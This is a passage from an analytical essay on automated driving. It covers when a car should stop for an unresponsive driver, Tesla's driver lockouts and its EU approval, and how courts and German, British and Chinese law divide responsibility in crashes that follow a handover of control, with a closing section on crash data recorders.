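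Drivers who arrive later face more danger because they don't see the car slow down. Suppose a van swerves around the stationary car and reveals it 100 metres ahead of a driver travelling at 130 km/h. She covers 54 metres before she reacts. Even if she then brakes at 8 m/s², she hits the car at about 86 km/h. The car's hazard lights help only if she can see them before the van swerves.

### When stopping is the smaller risk

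An illustrative calculation can compare the danger of standing in traffic with that of driving on. Let *m* be the risk of the stopping manoeuvre, *s* the risk for each minute at a standstill and *T* the number of minutes before the car moves or somebody removes it. Let *c* be the risk for each minute of driving on without a driver. Stopping and driving on are equally risky when the car would otherwise have continued for

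(*m* + *sT*) / *c* minutes

The table uses invented units of risk and assumes that the car stays stopped for 20 minutes. It also assumes that continuing to drive carries a risk of 10 units a minute with an unsupervised assistance system, and 0.5 units a minute with a Level 3 system inside its domain.

| Stopping place | *m* | *s* | Total risk of stopping | Break-even, assistance system | Break-even, Level 3 |
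|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own lane | 2 | 3 | 62 | 6.2 min | 124 min |
| Hard shoulder | 4 | 0.3 | 10 | 1 min | 20 min |
| Refuge | 4 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.5 min | 10 min |

In all three places, stopping is safer if the driver of a car with an assistance system is going to sleep for half an hour, but driving on is safer if she is reading a message and will look up in 20 seconds. The system can't determine which is the case, so it should warn her several times before it stops the car.

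The risk of stopping in the lane depends heavily on how long the vehicle stands still. If braking wakes the driver and she drives off after one minute, the risk falls from 62 units to 5, and the break-even time falls from over six minutes to 30 seconds. An automatic emergency call could also shorten the wait for help.

On these figures, driving further to reach a better place to stop is often worthwhile. Stopping in a refuge rather than in the lane saves 57 units, so even an unsupervised assistance system could drive for up to 5.7 minutes, or more than seven kilometres at 80 km/h, to reach one. The result would change if the driver urgently needed medical help or if the system was likely to miss a hazard on the way.

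The table's ranking of the three places is plausible, though the table does not give the true risks, which nobody has measured well enough. The ranking supports requiring the car to stop in the best place it can safely reach. A rule requiring an immediate stop would leave more cars stopped in live lanes.

### False detections, bad places and damaged systems

A car might stop because its camera mistakes an attentive driver for an inattentive one. She would hear the warnings and respond, so the system would usually have to miss her response as well. Needless stops should therefore be much rarer than needless warnings. But if a system made one needless stop in every million hours of use, ten million cars that each used it for 200 hours a year would still make 2,000 such stops a year. The driver's override should therefore work during a safe stop too.

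Stopping in a tunnel is much worse than stopping in an ordinary motorway lane, because the car may block the way out during a fire and emergency services may struggle to reach it. Driving through a two-kilometre tunnel at 80 km/h takes 90 seconds. On the figures above, that adds 15 units of risk for an unsupervised assistance system, far less than the 62 for stopping in a lane. The car should normally leave the tunnel before stopping if it can.

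Level crossings are not a problem for systems under Regulation 157, which work only on motorway-type roads, but assistance systems can operate elsewhere. Baio (2025), in *Tesla self-driving function fails at some railroad crossings, drivers warn*, reported complaints from American owners that their cars had ignored level crossings or stopped on the tracks. These are drivers' accounts and do not concern cars responding to ignored warnings, but they suggest that a system might not recognise a crossing when it chooses where to stop. A map of crossings would be a sensible second check, and the car would usually need to travel only a few more metres to clear the tracks.

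The hardest case is a car too badly damaged to stop well. If the steering has failed, the car may only be able to stop in its lane. A rule that always required cars to stop on the hard shoulder would be impossible to meet in such cases.

Under Regulation 171, an assistance system that detects a fault affecting safe operation must end its assistance safely, gradually if possible, and inform the driver. This works if the driver is alert, but if she is asleep, the fault may disable the equipment that would have stopped the car. Backup steering and braking would solve much of the problem, but they are expensive, and a fault should rarely coincide with an unresponsive driver. It seems reasonable to require such backups for Level 3 systems first, because their users may stop watching the road.

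### Drivers who rely on the stop

Drivers may take more risks if they know the car will stop for them. A tired driver might set off on a long journey because she expects the car to stop if she falls asleep. The requirement would then cause some of the incidents it is meant to make safer.

Drivers would have to become much more careless to cancel the benefit of a safe stop. Suppose the stop removes 60% of the harm that follows when a driver ignores all the warnings. Total harm would increase only if the number of such incidents rose to more than 2.5 times its previous level. If the stop removed only 20% of the harm, perhaps because the vehicle stopped in a poor location, a rise of more than 25% would be enough.

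Little public evidence shows how drivers change their behaviour once they know the vehicle will stop if they ignore its warnings. It is still plausible that they would rely on it too much, since the NTSB found that the driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash had relied too much on the system. Manufacturers can discourage this by making the stop unpleasant or by temporarily disabling the system.

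### Locking the driver out

| Rule or system | What triggers the lockout | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157 | Any safe stop | Until the driver restarts the car |
| Regulation 171 | At the latest, a second stop for an unresponsive driver in one drive | Until the driver restarts the car |
| Tesla's supervised system | Ignoring a series of warnings | The rest of the drive |
| Tesla's supervised system | Five such lockouts | One week |

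The lockouts in the two UN rules are mild. A driver can end either one by switching the car off and on again, which may take less than a minute. Restarting the car is a deliberate step before she can use the system again, but it does little to deter someone who regularly ignores warnings.

Tesla's penalties are stricter. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's Model S owner's manual, calls it a "strikeout" when the system switches off for the rest of a trip because of inattention. A driver who gets five strikeouts is suspended from using the system for a week. Tesla removes a strikeout after three and a half days without another, so a driver who got one every four days would never be suspended, even with about 90 a year. Counting strikeouts over several months would catch this pattern.

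A lockout can also do harm, because it makes a drowsy driver steer by hand when she is least able to do it well. Tesla preserves some protection by leaving adaptive cruise control and its active safety features available during a suspension. A driver who has to steer will also notice the car drifting if she looks away for long.

Strikeouts can also be unfair. Tesla counts them together for everyone who drives a particular car, so one person's phone use can make another person lose access to the system. A driver who faints may receive the same strikeout as one who was watching a video, though she has done nothing wrong. Long suspensions are easiest to justify for repeated distraction, particularly if the company lets drivers contest mistakes. After a medical emergency, checking that the driver is well enough to continue would be more useful than a suspension.

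### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's assistance system can also steer through towns and change lanes by itself. In Europe, the driver may take her hands off the wheel in some conditions. A camera in the cabin checks that she is watching the road and that her hands are free.

If the driver repeatedly ignores the warnings, the system shuts down for the rest of the drive and tells her to steer. If she still doesn't, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. The manual gives no times for these steps.

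The manual also does not specify whether the car keeps steering while it slows. The Next Web (2026) reported that the version approved in the Netherlands disables itself and returns steering to a driver who does not respond to its alerts. The car should keep steering at that point. At 100 km/h, a car pointing one degree away from the direction of the lane moves sideways by almost half a metre a second, so it could cross the lane marking in about two seconds, long before it had stopped.

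The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved the system on 10 April 2026 under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation, which allows new technology that does not fully comply with existing rules if it is at least as safe. Jakobi explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the system does not fully meet Regulation 171. RDW had tested it for more than 18 months, with over 1,000 test runs of its own.

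RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, issued after a parliamentary debate in June, reported that nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is an average of about 600 kilometres per car. Even if there were no incidents, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in every eight million kilometres. The drivers were also supposed to be supervising, so the record is weak evidence of how the cars would perform without them. RDW did not publish how often the cars had stopped for an unresponsive driver, or where. It requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and those reports could supply that information.

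In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) called for public evidence on how well the driver monitoring works and how hands-off driving affects reaction times. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC objected that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across the EU based on one national approval. The type of road also affects how safely a vehicle can stop, since many rural roads have no hard shoulder and some have blind bends.

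Tesla has since made the system more restrictive. Jakobi reports that it now gives attention warnings earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. Drivers can set it to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. Tesla also renamed it from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving. The earlier warnings should reduce the distance an inattentive driver travels before the car begins to stop.

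As of 5 December 2026, EU countries had not voted on EU-wide approval. The vote is due on 15 December, and approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, which had earlier raised concerns about speed and driver monitoring, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). By Jakobi's count, twelve EU countries, not including Germany, had recognised the Dutch approval by early December. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months.

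## Who is responsible when a crash follows a change of control

When a car crashes during or just after a change of control, responsibility often depends on when the change was complete. A court could decide that it was complete when the system asked the driver to take over, when she touched the controls, or when she could reasonably have acted.

### When a handover is complete

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 130 km/h while the fallback user watches a film. The system issues a takeover request one second before the car hits a stationary lorry. The car covers 36 metres in that second, but an average driver needs almost three seconds to start steering or braking.

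If the handover counts as complete as soon as the system requests it, the fallback user is responsible even for a crash she could not have prevented. Manufacturers would also have little reason to make their systems request a handover early, because a request in the last second before a crash would shift responsibility as fully as a request made a minute before.

If a handover counts as complete when the fallback user touches the controls, responsibility would depend on luck, and the rule would penalise users for trying to help. A user who grabs the wheel a tenth of a second before impact, with less than four metres to go, would be responsible for the crash, but one who never looks up would not.

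If a handover is complete only when the fallback user could reasonably have acted, the company behind the system stays responsible until then, whether or not the user has reached the wheel. This fits the principle that people should not answer for what they could not influence. Its weakness is that nobody knows the moment in advance, since it depends on the traffic and on what the user was doing. The standard also has to be what a fallback user who had stayed awake and seated could have done, because otherwise a sleeping one would never become responsible.

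At Level 2, the driver must supervise throughout, so her time to act begins when an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. If a lorry was visible for eight seconds, a warning in the last second does not excuse her.

### Autopilot's last-second disengagements

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) summarises an investigation into Teslas that hit stationary emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. In 16 such crashes, Autopilot disengaged on average less than one second before the first impact.

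The figure is an average, so it does not show that Autopilot disengaged this late in every crash. The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* misreported it as 16 separate instances. The figure is also weak evidence for the popular theory that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off so that the driver would take the blame. NHTSA drew no such conclusion, and switching off just before a crash would not keep it out of the federal statistics because, as The Drive explains, US carmakers must report crashes in which the system was active at any time in the previous 30 seconds.

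The more important evidence is that, before Autopilot disengaged, the drivers had mostly satisfied Tesla's monitoring but failed to supervise the car. Where video existed, they could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, every driver had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine of the eleven cars gave no driver-engagement alert until the last minute before the crash, and four of those gave none at all during that use of Autopilot.

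NHTSA found the same pattern in a much larger set of crashes. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), released when the investigation closed, describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. For 109 frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
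|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

Most of these drivers had time to act, so the reasonable-time test would usually make them responsible to some degree, but it would not clear Tesla. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged, and it noted in its 2022 summary that a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly when the misuse is foreseeable.

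The 2024 analysis also identified 111 crashes in which the driver appeared to have cancelled the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. Investigators examined 55 in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. A rule based on touching the controls would count these as completed handovers, although the drivers may not have known they had to steer. Autopilot's design contributed to the problem. It resisted the driver's steering and then switched lane centring off, whereas the other makers' systems that NHTSA tested paused lane centring when the driver steered and then resumed it.

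### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, and caught fire. The crash killed three university students, according to Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, an assistance system. Roadworks had closed its lane and diverted traffic to the opposite carriageway.

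Xiaomi published a timeline based on data it had given the police, which Gizmochina (2025) reproduced.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The system is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:44:24 | It detects an obstacle, warns the driver and starts to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes control, steers 22 degrees left and brakes at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steers 1 degree right and brakes at 38% |
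| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

The driver had manual control for at most about three seconds. Under a rule based on touching the controls, the handover was complete and the driver was responsible for the last part of the drive. It is much less clear whether the driver could still have avoided the barrier. Global Times reported that the warning came two to four seconds before the collision. At the recorded speeds, the car covered roughly 60 to 120 metres in that time. A driver who took one second to react and then braked at 8 m/s² would have needed about 97 metres to stop, which was possible with four seconds' warning but not with two.

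The driver may have had a chance to act before the warning. They were supervising a Level 2 system and should have been watching for roadworks. Fortune (2025) reported that the car had earlier issued alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel. How much this matters depends on how far away the signs and barriers were visible at night. Xiaomi's timeline does not include that distance, or the reason the system detected the closed lane so late when the car was travelling at 116 km/h. The driver's late takeover and the system's late detection could both have caused the crash.

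### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an American jury had to divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts, most of which were undisputed.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, along a dark, two-lane rural road. The owner's manual said the automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph (72 km/h) there, but McGee overrode it by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph (100 km/h) while the car continued to steer. About 66 seconds before the crash, a message on the display warned him that the cruise control would not brake.

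McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car gave no audible warning and did not brake. It ran through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

Autopilot had disengaged about 1.65 seconds before impact and shown a visual alert, but no cause was recorded. At 62 mph the car covered about 46 metres in that time. It needed about 48 metres to stop under hard braking, so even an instant response would have come slightly too late. But McGee admitted that if he had been looking, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), or about 11 seconds. The late disengagement therefore does little to settle how much he was to blame.

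In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, 2025). Tesla owed about $43 million of the roughly $129 million in compensation. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to $243 million.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored drivers with a camera and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. It argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it, and that none would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator.

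Tesla's reply to the braking claim is fairly strong, because one of the plaintiffs' own experts had conceded that he never conclusively said the automatic braking should have activated. Its reply to the supervision claim is weaker. In the three months that McGee had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, after which he often shifted into Park and back into Drive to restore Autopilot. Tesla could have suspended his access without a new sensor. An expert for the plaintiffs said that the stricter rules Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have suspended him before the crash. He might still have looked down for his phone in a car without Autopilot, as she acknowledged, but he would have known that nothing else was steering.

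According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports Tesla in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that the verdict punishes a company for adding a safety feature and that braking for obstacles outside the lane would cause more false alarms. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce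 (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling has been reported since.

Tesla's argument that the driver had taken control is harder to answer in the fatal crash of June 2026, in which a Tesla left a residential street in Texas at 73 mph (117 km/h) and hit a house. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* confirms that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, whereas McGee never pressed his by more than 20%. A full press is much better evidence that a driver had taken control, though he could have mistaken the accelerator for the brake. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) notes that both cars drove off the road into a large, visible object, so Tesla may still have to explain why its safety systems did not prevent the crash or make it less severe.

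### German, British and Chinese rules

The *Benavides* jury divided responsibility after the crash. Germany and the United Kingdom have tried to define some of the responsibility for automated driving in advance, and China is considering a law that would do the same.

| | Germany: Road Traffic Act | UK: Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | China: draft traffic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the driver's seat | Remains the driver in law (section 1a) | Is the "user-in-charge" while the system drives (section 46) | Depends on whether the autonomous function is active |
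| Warning | Must leave enough time to take over (section 1a) | A "transition demand" with a set period to respond (section 7) | A separate Level 3 standard covers takeover |
| Duty to take over | Without delay, when asked or when the need is obvious (section 1b) | By the end of the transition period | On request, at Level 3 |
| Traffic offences | The driver answers for breaches of her own duties | The user-in-charge is immune from offences arising from how the car drives (section 47) | The maker or importer handles violations while the function is active |
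| Status in December 2026 | In force since 2017 | Full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 | First reading on 25 August 2026 |

Section 1b of the German act lets the driver turn her attention away from the traffic, provided she stays alert enough to notice when she must take over. She must also take over without being asked if obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer work as intended. The act still treats her as the driver while the system is driving, so the ordinary rules on drivers' liability apply to her, though she is not responsible for everything the car does.

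The British immunity covers offences such as careless driving and speeding, but not matters unrelated to how the car drives, such as insurance. It ends if the user-in-charge has not taken over by the end of the transition period, even though the car must still be able to deal safely with her failure to respond. The company that obtained the system's authorisation is responsible to the regulator for how the system drives.

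Germany and Britain also separate blame from compensation, so victims do not have to wait for experts to agree on who was in control. In Germany the car's registered keeper is liable to victims without proof of fault, and the keeper's insurer normally pays. The statutory limit for deaths and injuries doubles to €10 million when an automated driving function causes the damage. In Britain, under a 2018 act, the insurer pays when a car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

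China's draft law is less settled. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law revisions* (2026) reports that the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for handling traffic violations committed while the autonomous function is active, which is narrower than having to pay for every crash. In *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, Huang (2026) reads the draft as making the manufacturer liable while a Level 3 system is active. By contrast, AutoTechInsight's *China proposes requiring automakers to handle fully autonomous vehicle violations* describes a rule for "fully autonomous mode" and says ordinary rules would still apply to assisted driving and to cars whose autonomous function is off. Whether Level 3 users get much protection will depend on the final definition of an autonomous vehicle. Sixth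 Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* reports that the draft also covers insurance.

### A crash six seconds into the request

A hypothetical crash shows how much these differences matter. A Level 3 car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway when it issues a takeover request for roadworks, giving the driver ten seconds to respond. She closes her laptop and looks up. Six seconds after the request, before she has touched the controls, the car hits a maintenance truck that the system failed to detect.

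In Germany the driver would have had to take over "without delay", which legally means without culpable delay. Six seconds to put away a laptop and look at the road seems reasonable, so she would have a good defence. But in a claim for damages the law presumes that the driver was at fault, and she would have to rebut this. If the truck's flashing lights had been obvious well before the request, her duty to take over could have started earlier. The keeper's insurer would pay the victims in any case and could then pursue the manufacturer over a defect.

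Britain's result is the clearest of the three for her. The transition period would still have four seconds to run, so she would remain the user-in-charge and be immune from prosecution for how the car drove. The insurer would pay the victims, and the regulator could investigate the company behind the system.

Under the Chinese draft, the manufacturer or importer would handle any traffic violation if the Level 3 system counts as an autonomous function, though who finally paid for the crash could still depend on fault, insurance and product-liability law. If the system does not count, the driver would face the ordinary rules.

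Now suppose she grabs the wheel at five seconds, which switches the system off, and hits the truck one second later. She has taken over promptly, as German law requires, and a court would probably judge her steering in light of the emergency. In Britain she is no longer the user-in-charge, because she is controlling the car. The immunity would not automatically cover her own steering, although a prosecutor would still have to show that she drove badly for someone in that position. Under the Chinese draft, the violation could become hers because the function is off. Taking control one second before the crash may therefore change who is responsible for it, even though she had no more chance of avoiding it.

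If a driver ignored a takeover request for ten seconds and another car hit hers after the deadline, during the safe stop, she would probably have breached her duty in Germany and lost her immunity in Britain. The system might still be partly to blame if it had chosen a bad place to stop.

The British approach gives drivers the most certainty because the car announces a handover period and the law protects them during it. To be fair to a driver who grabs the wheel, the protection should also cover her until she could reasonably have regained control. Chinese lawmakers could add the same provision while their text is still a draft.

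### The moral crumple zone

The driver who grabs the wheel at five seconds resembles the people Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone" when people hold them responsible for what an automated system did, even though they had only limited control over it. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology and the companies behind it.

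Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while an indicator light led operators to think it had closed. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, which left the pilots to fly by hand in a confusing situation. The operators made serious mistakes in both cases, but Elish argued that accounts centred on those mistakes tend to hide the design decisions that made them likely. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the car's operator but not Uber, although the NTSB had also criticised the company.

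Drivers who accept a duty to respond should arguably answer for breaking it. In return for accepting that duty, a fallback user may read or watch a film while the car drives. If users faced no consequences for ignoring requests to take over, more of them would sleep, and other people on the road would bear much of the risk. McGee knew that he was supposed to watch the road, but he chose to reach for his phone at 62 mph.

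This reply is convincing only if the driver understood the duty she accepted and could perform it. A driver can press a button without understanding the duty that comes with it. The Florida court's order mentions a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. China's new standard addresses part of this problem by requiring manufacturers to explain a system's limits and the user's responsibilities in manuals, online and on the car's displays, according to China Daily (2026). But even a driver who has read all of this cannot respond in one second while watching a film, so she cannot accept a duty to do so.

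Breaking the duty also does not make the driver responsible for everything that follows. It is fair to penalise her for sleeping through a ten-second request, but if the system then drives into a lorry it should have detected, most of the blame for the collision belongs to the company behind the system. The FIA similarly argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is performing the driving task.

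*Benavides* shows that the driver does not always take all the blame. The jury held McGee mainly responsible but also made Tesla pay for its part. Reaching that verdict took more than six years and a trial with expert witnesses. Most crashes will never receive that much scrutiny, so a driver who had control for only one second before the crash may still be blamed by default.

### What data recorders have to show

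To divide responsibility fairly, investigators need to know which functions were active, what the system had detected, what warnings the driver received and what the driver did. A record of only the last instant before a crash would mislead them, because it would show the driver in control both in the Xiaomi crash and in many of the accidental overrides that NHTSA studied.

Regulation 157 requires a recorder that stores each activation and deactivation, takeover request, emergency manoeuvre and safe stop, along with any suppression of the driver's input. For a deactivation or a takeover request, it also stores the reason, such as a system fault or steering by the driver. German law separately requires the car to store the time and position whenever control changes between driver and system, the system requests a takeover or a fault occurs. The draft of China's Level 3 standard also required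 a data recorder, The Asia Business Daily reported.

These records would settle many disputes about who was driving, but Regulation 157 only requires timestamps accurate to within one second. That is enough to show that a driver ignored a request for ten seconds, but too coarse for the Xiaomi crash, where one second could determine whether the driver had room to stop. The regulation does require the recorder to preserve the order of events that share a timestamp, so investigators can at least tell whether the driver steered before or after the system switched off.

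Ordinary crash recorders measure speed and pedal use more often, but only for a short time. The long-standing US standard covers the last five seconds before a crash, so a recorder that follows it would miss the takeover request in the hypothetical crash, which came six seconds before impact. In December 2024, NHTSA issued a rule to extend the period to 20 seconds, with ten measurements a second. That would cover the request, but a record of speed and pedal use doesn't show which system was driving.

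Thirty seconds would be a better minimum recording time for automated cars, because it covers a ten-second takeover request and a normal safe stop. The recorder should timestamp the system's state, its warnings and the driver's inputs with the same clock, accurate to a tenth of a second. This would take up little storage compared with the video that many cars already store.

A record is also of little use if the people who need it cannot get it. Electrek (2025), which was strongly critical of Tesla, reported that in *Benavides* the car packaged its sensor video and other data within about three minutes of the crash, sent the file to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Tesla had said it did not have this "collision snapshot". Experts for the plaintiffs later recovered data from the car's computer, and The Spokesman-Review reported that the snapshot showed what the cameras had detected, including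 the woman who died. Tesla denies a cover-up and notes in its motion that the judge rejected the claim that it had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Even on Tesla's account, a victim should not have to hire a forensic engineer to get such basic evidence from the company she is suing.

German law requires the keeper to arrange for the release of the stored data when someone needs it for a legal claim after a crash. Other countries could adopt a similar rule and require manufacturers to give investigators a readable copy. The car also needs to be preserved. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports that the lawyer Mike Nelson advised Tesla owners to ask their insurer to hold a wrecked car until they know what happened, since the insurer will probably write it off.

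Many crashes never reach the manufacturer's records. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received crash data when an airbag or similar device had deployed, and airbags deploy in about 18% of crashes reported to the police. A broken antenna or a lack of mobile coverage can also stop a car from sending data. Published crash rates based on such data can be too low, and a driver in a minor crash may have no remote copy of the data to support her account.

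Better recorders would still not show what the driver understood. In 37 of 43 Autopilot crashes with detailed logs, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second, but that shows almost nothing about whether they had seen the danger. Video from a cabin camera could show a driver looking down or asleep, but it would also record passengers and, with sound, private conversations. Storing only a short silent clip around each takeover request or crash would limit the intrusion. Investigators would still have to judge from the driver's movements whether they knew that the car had handed over control.
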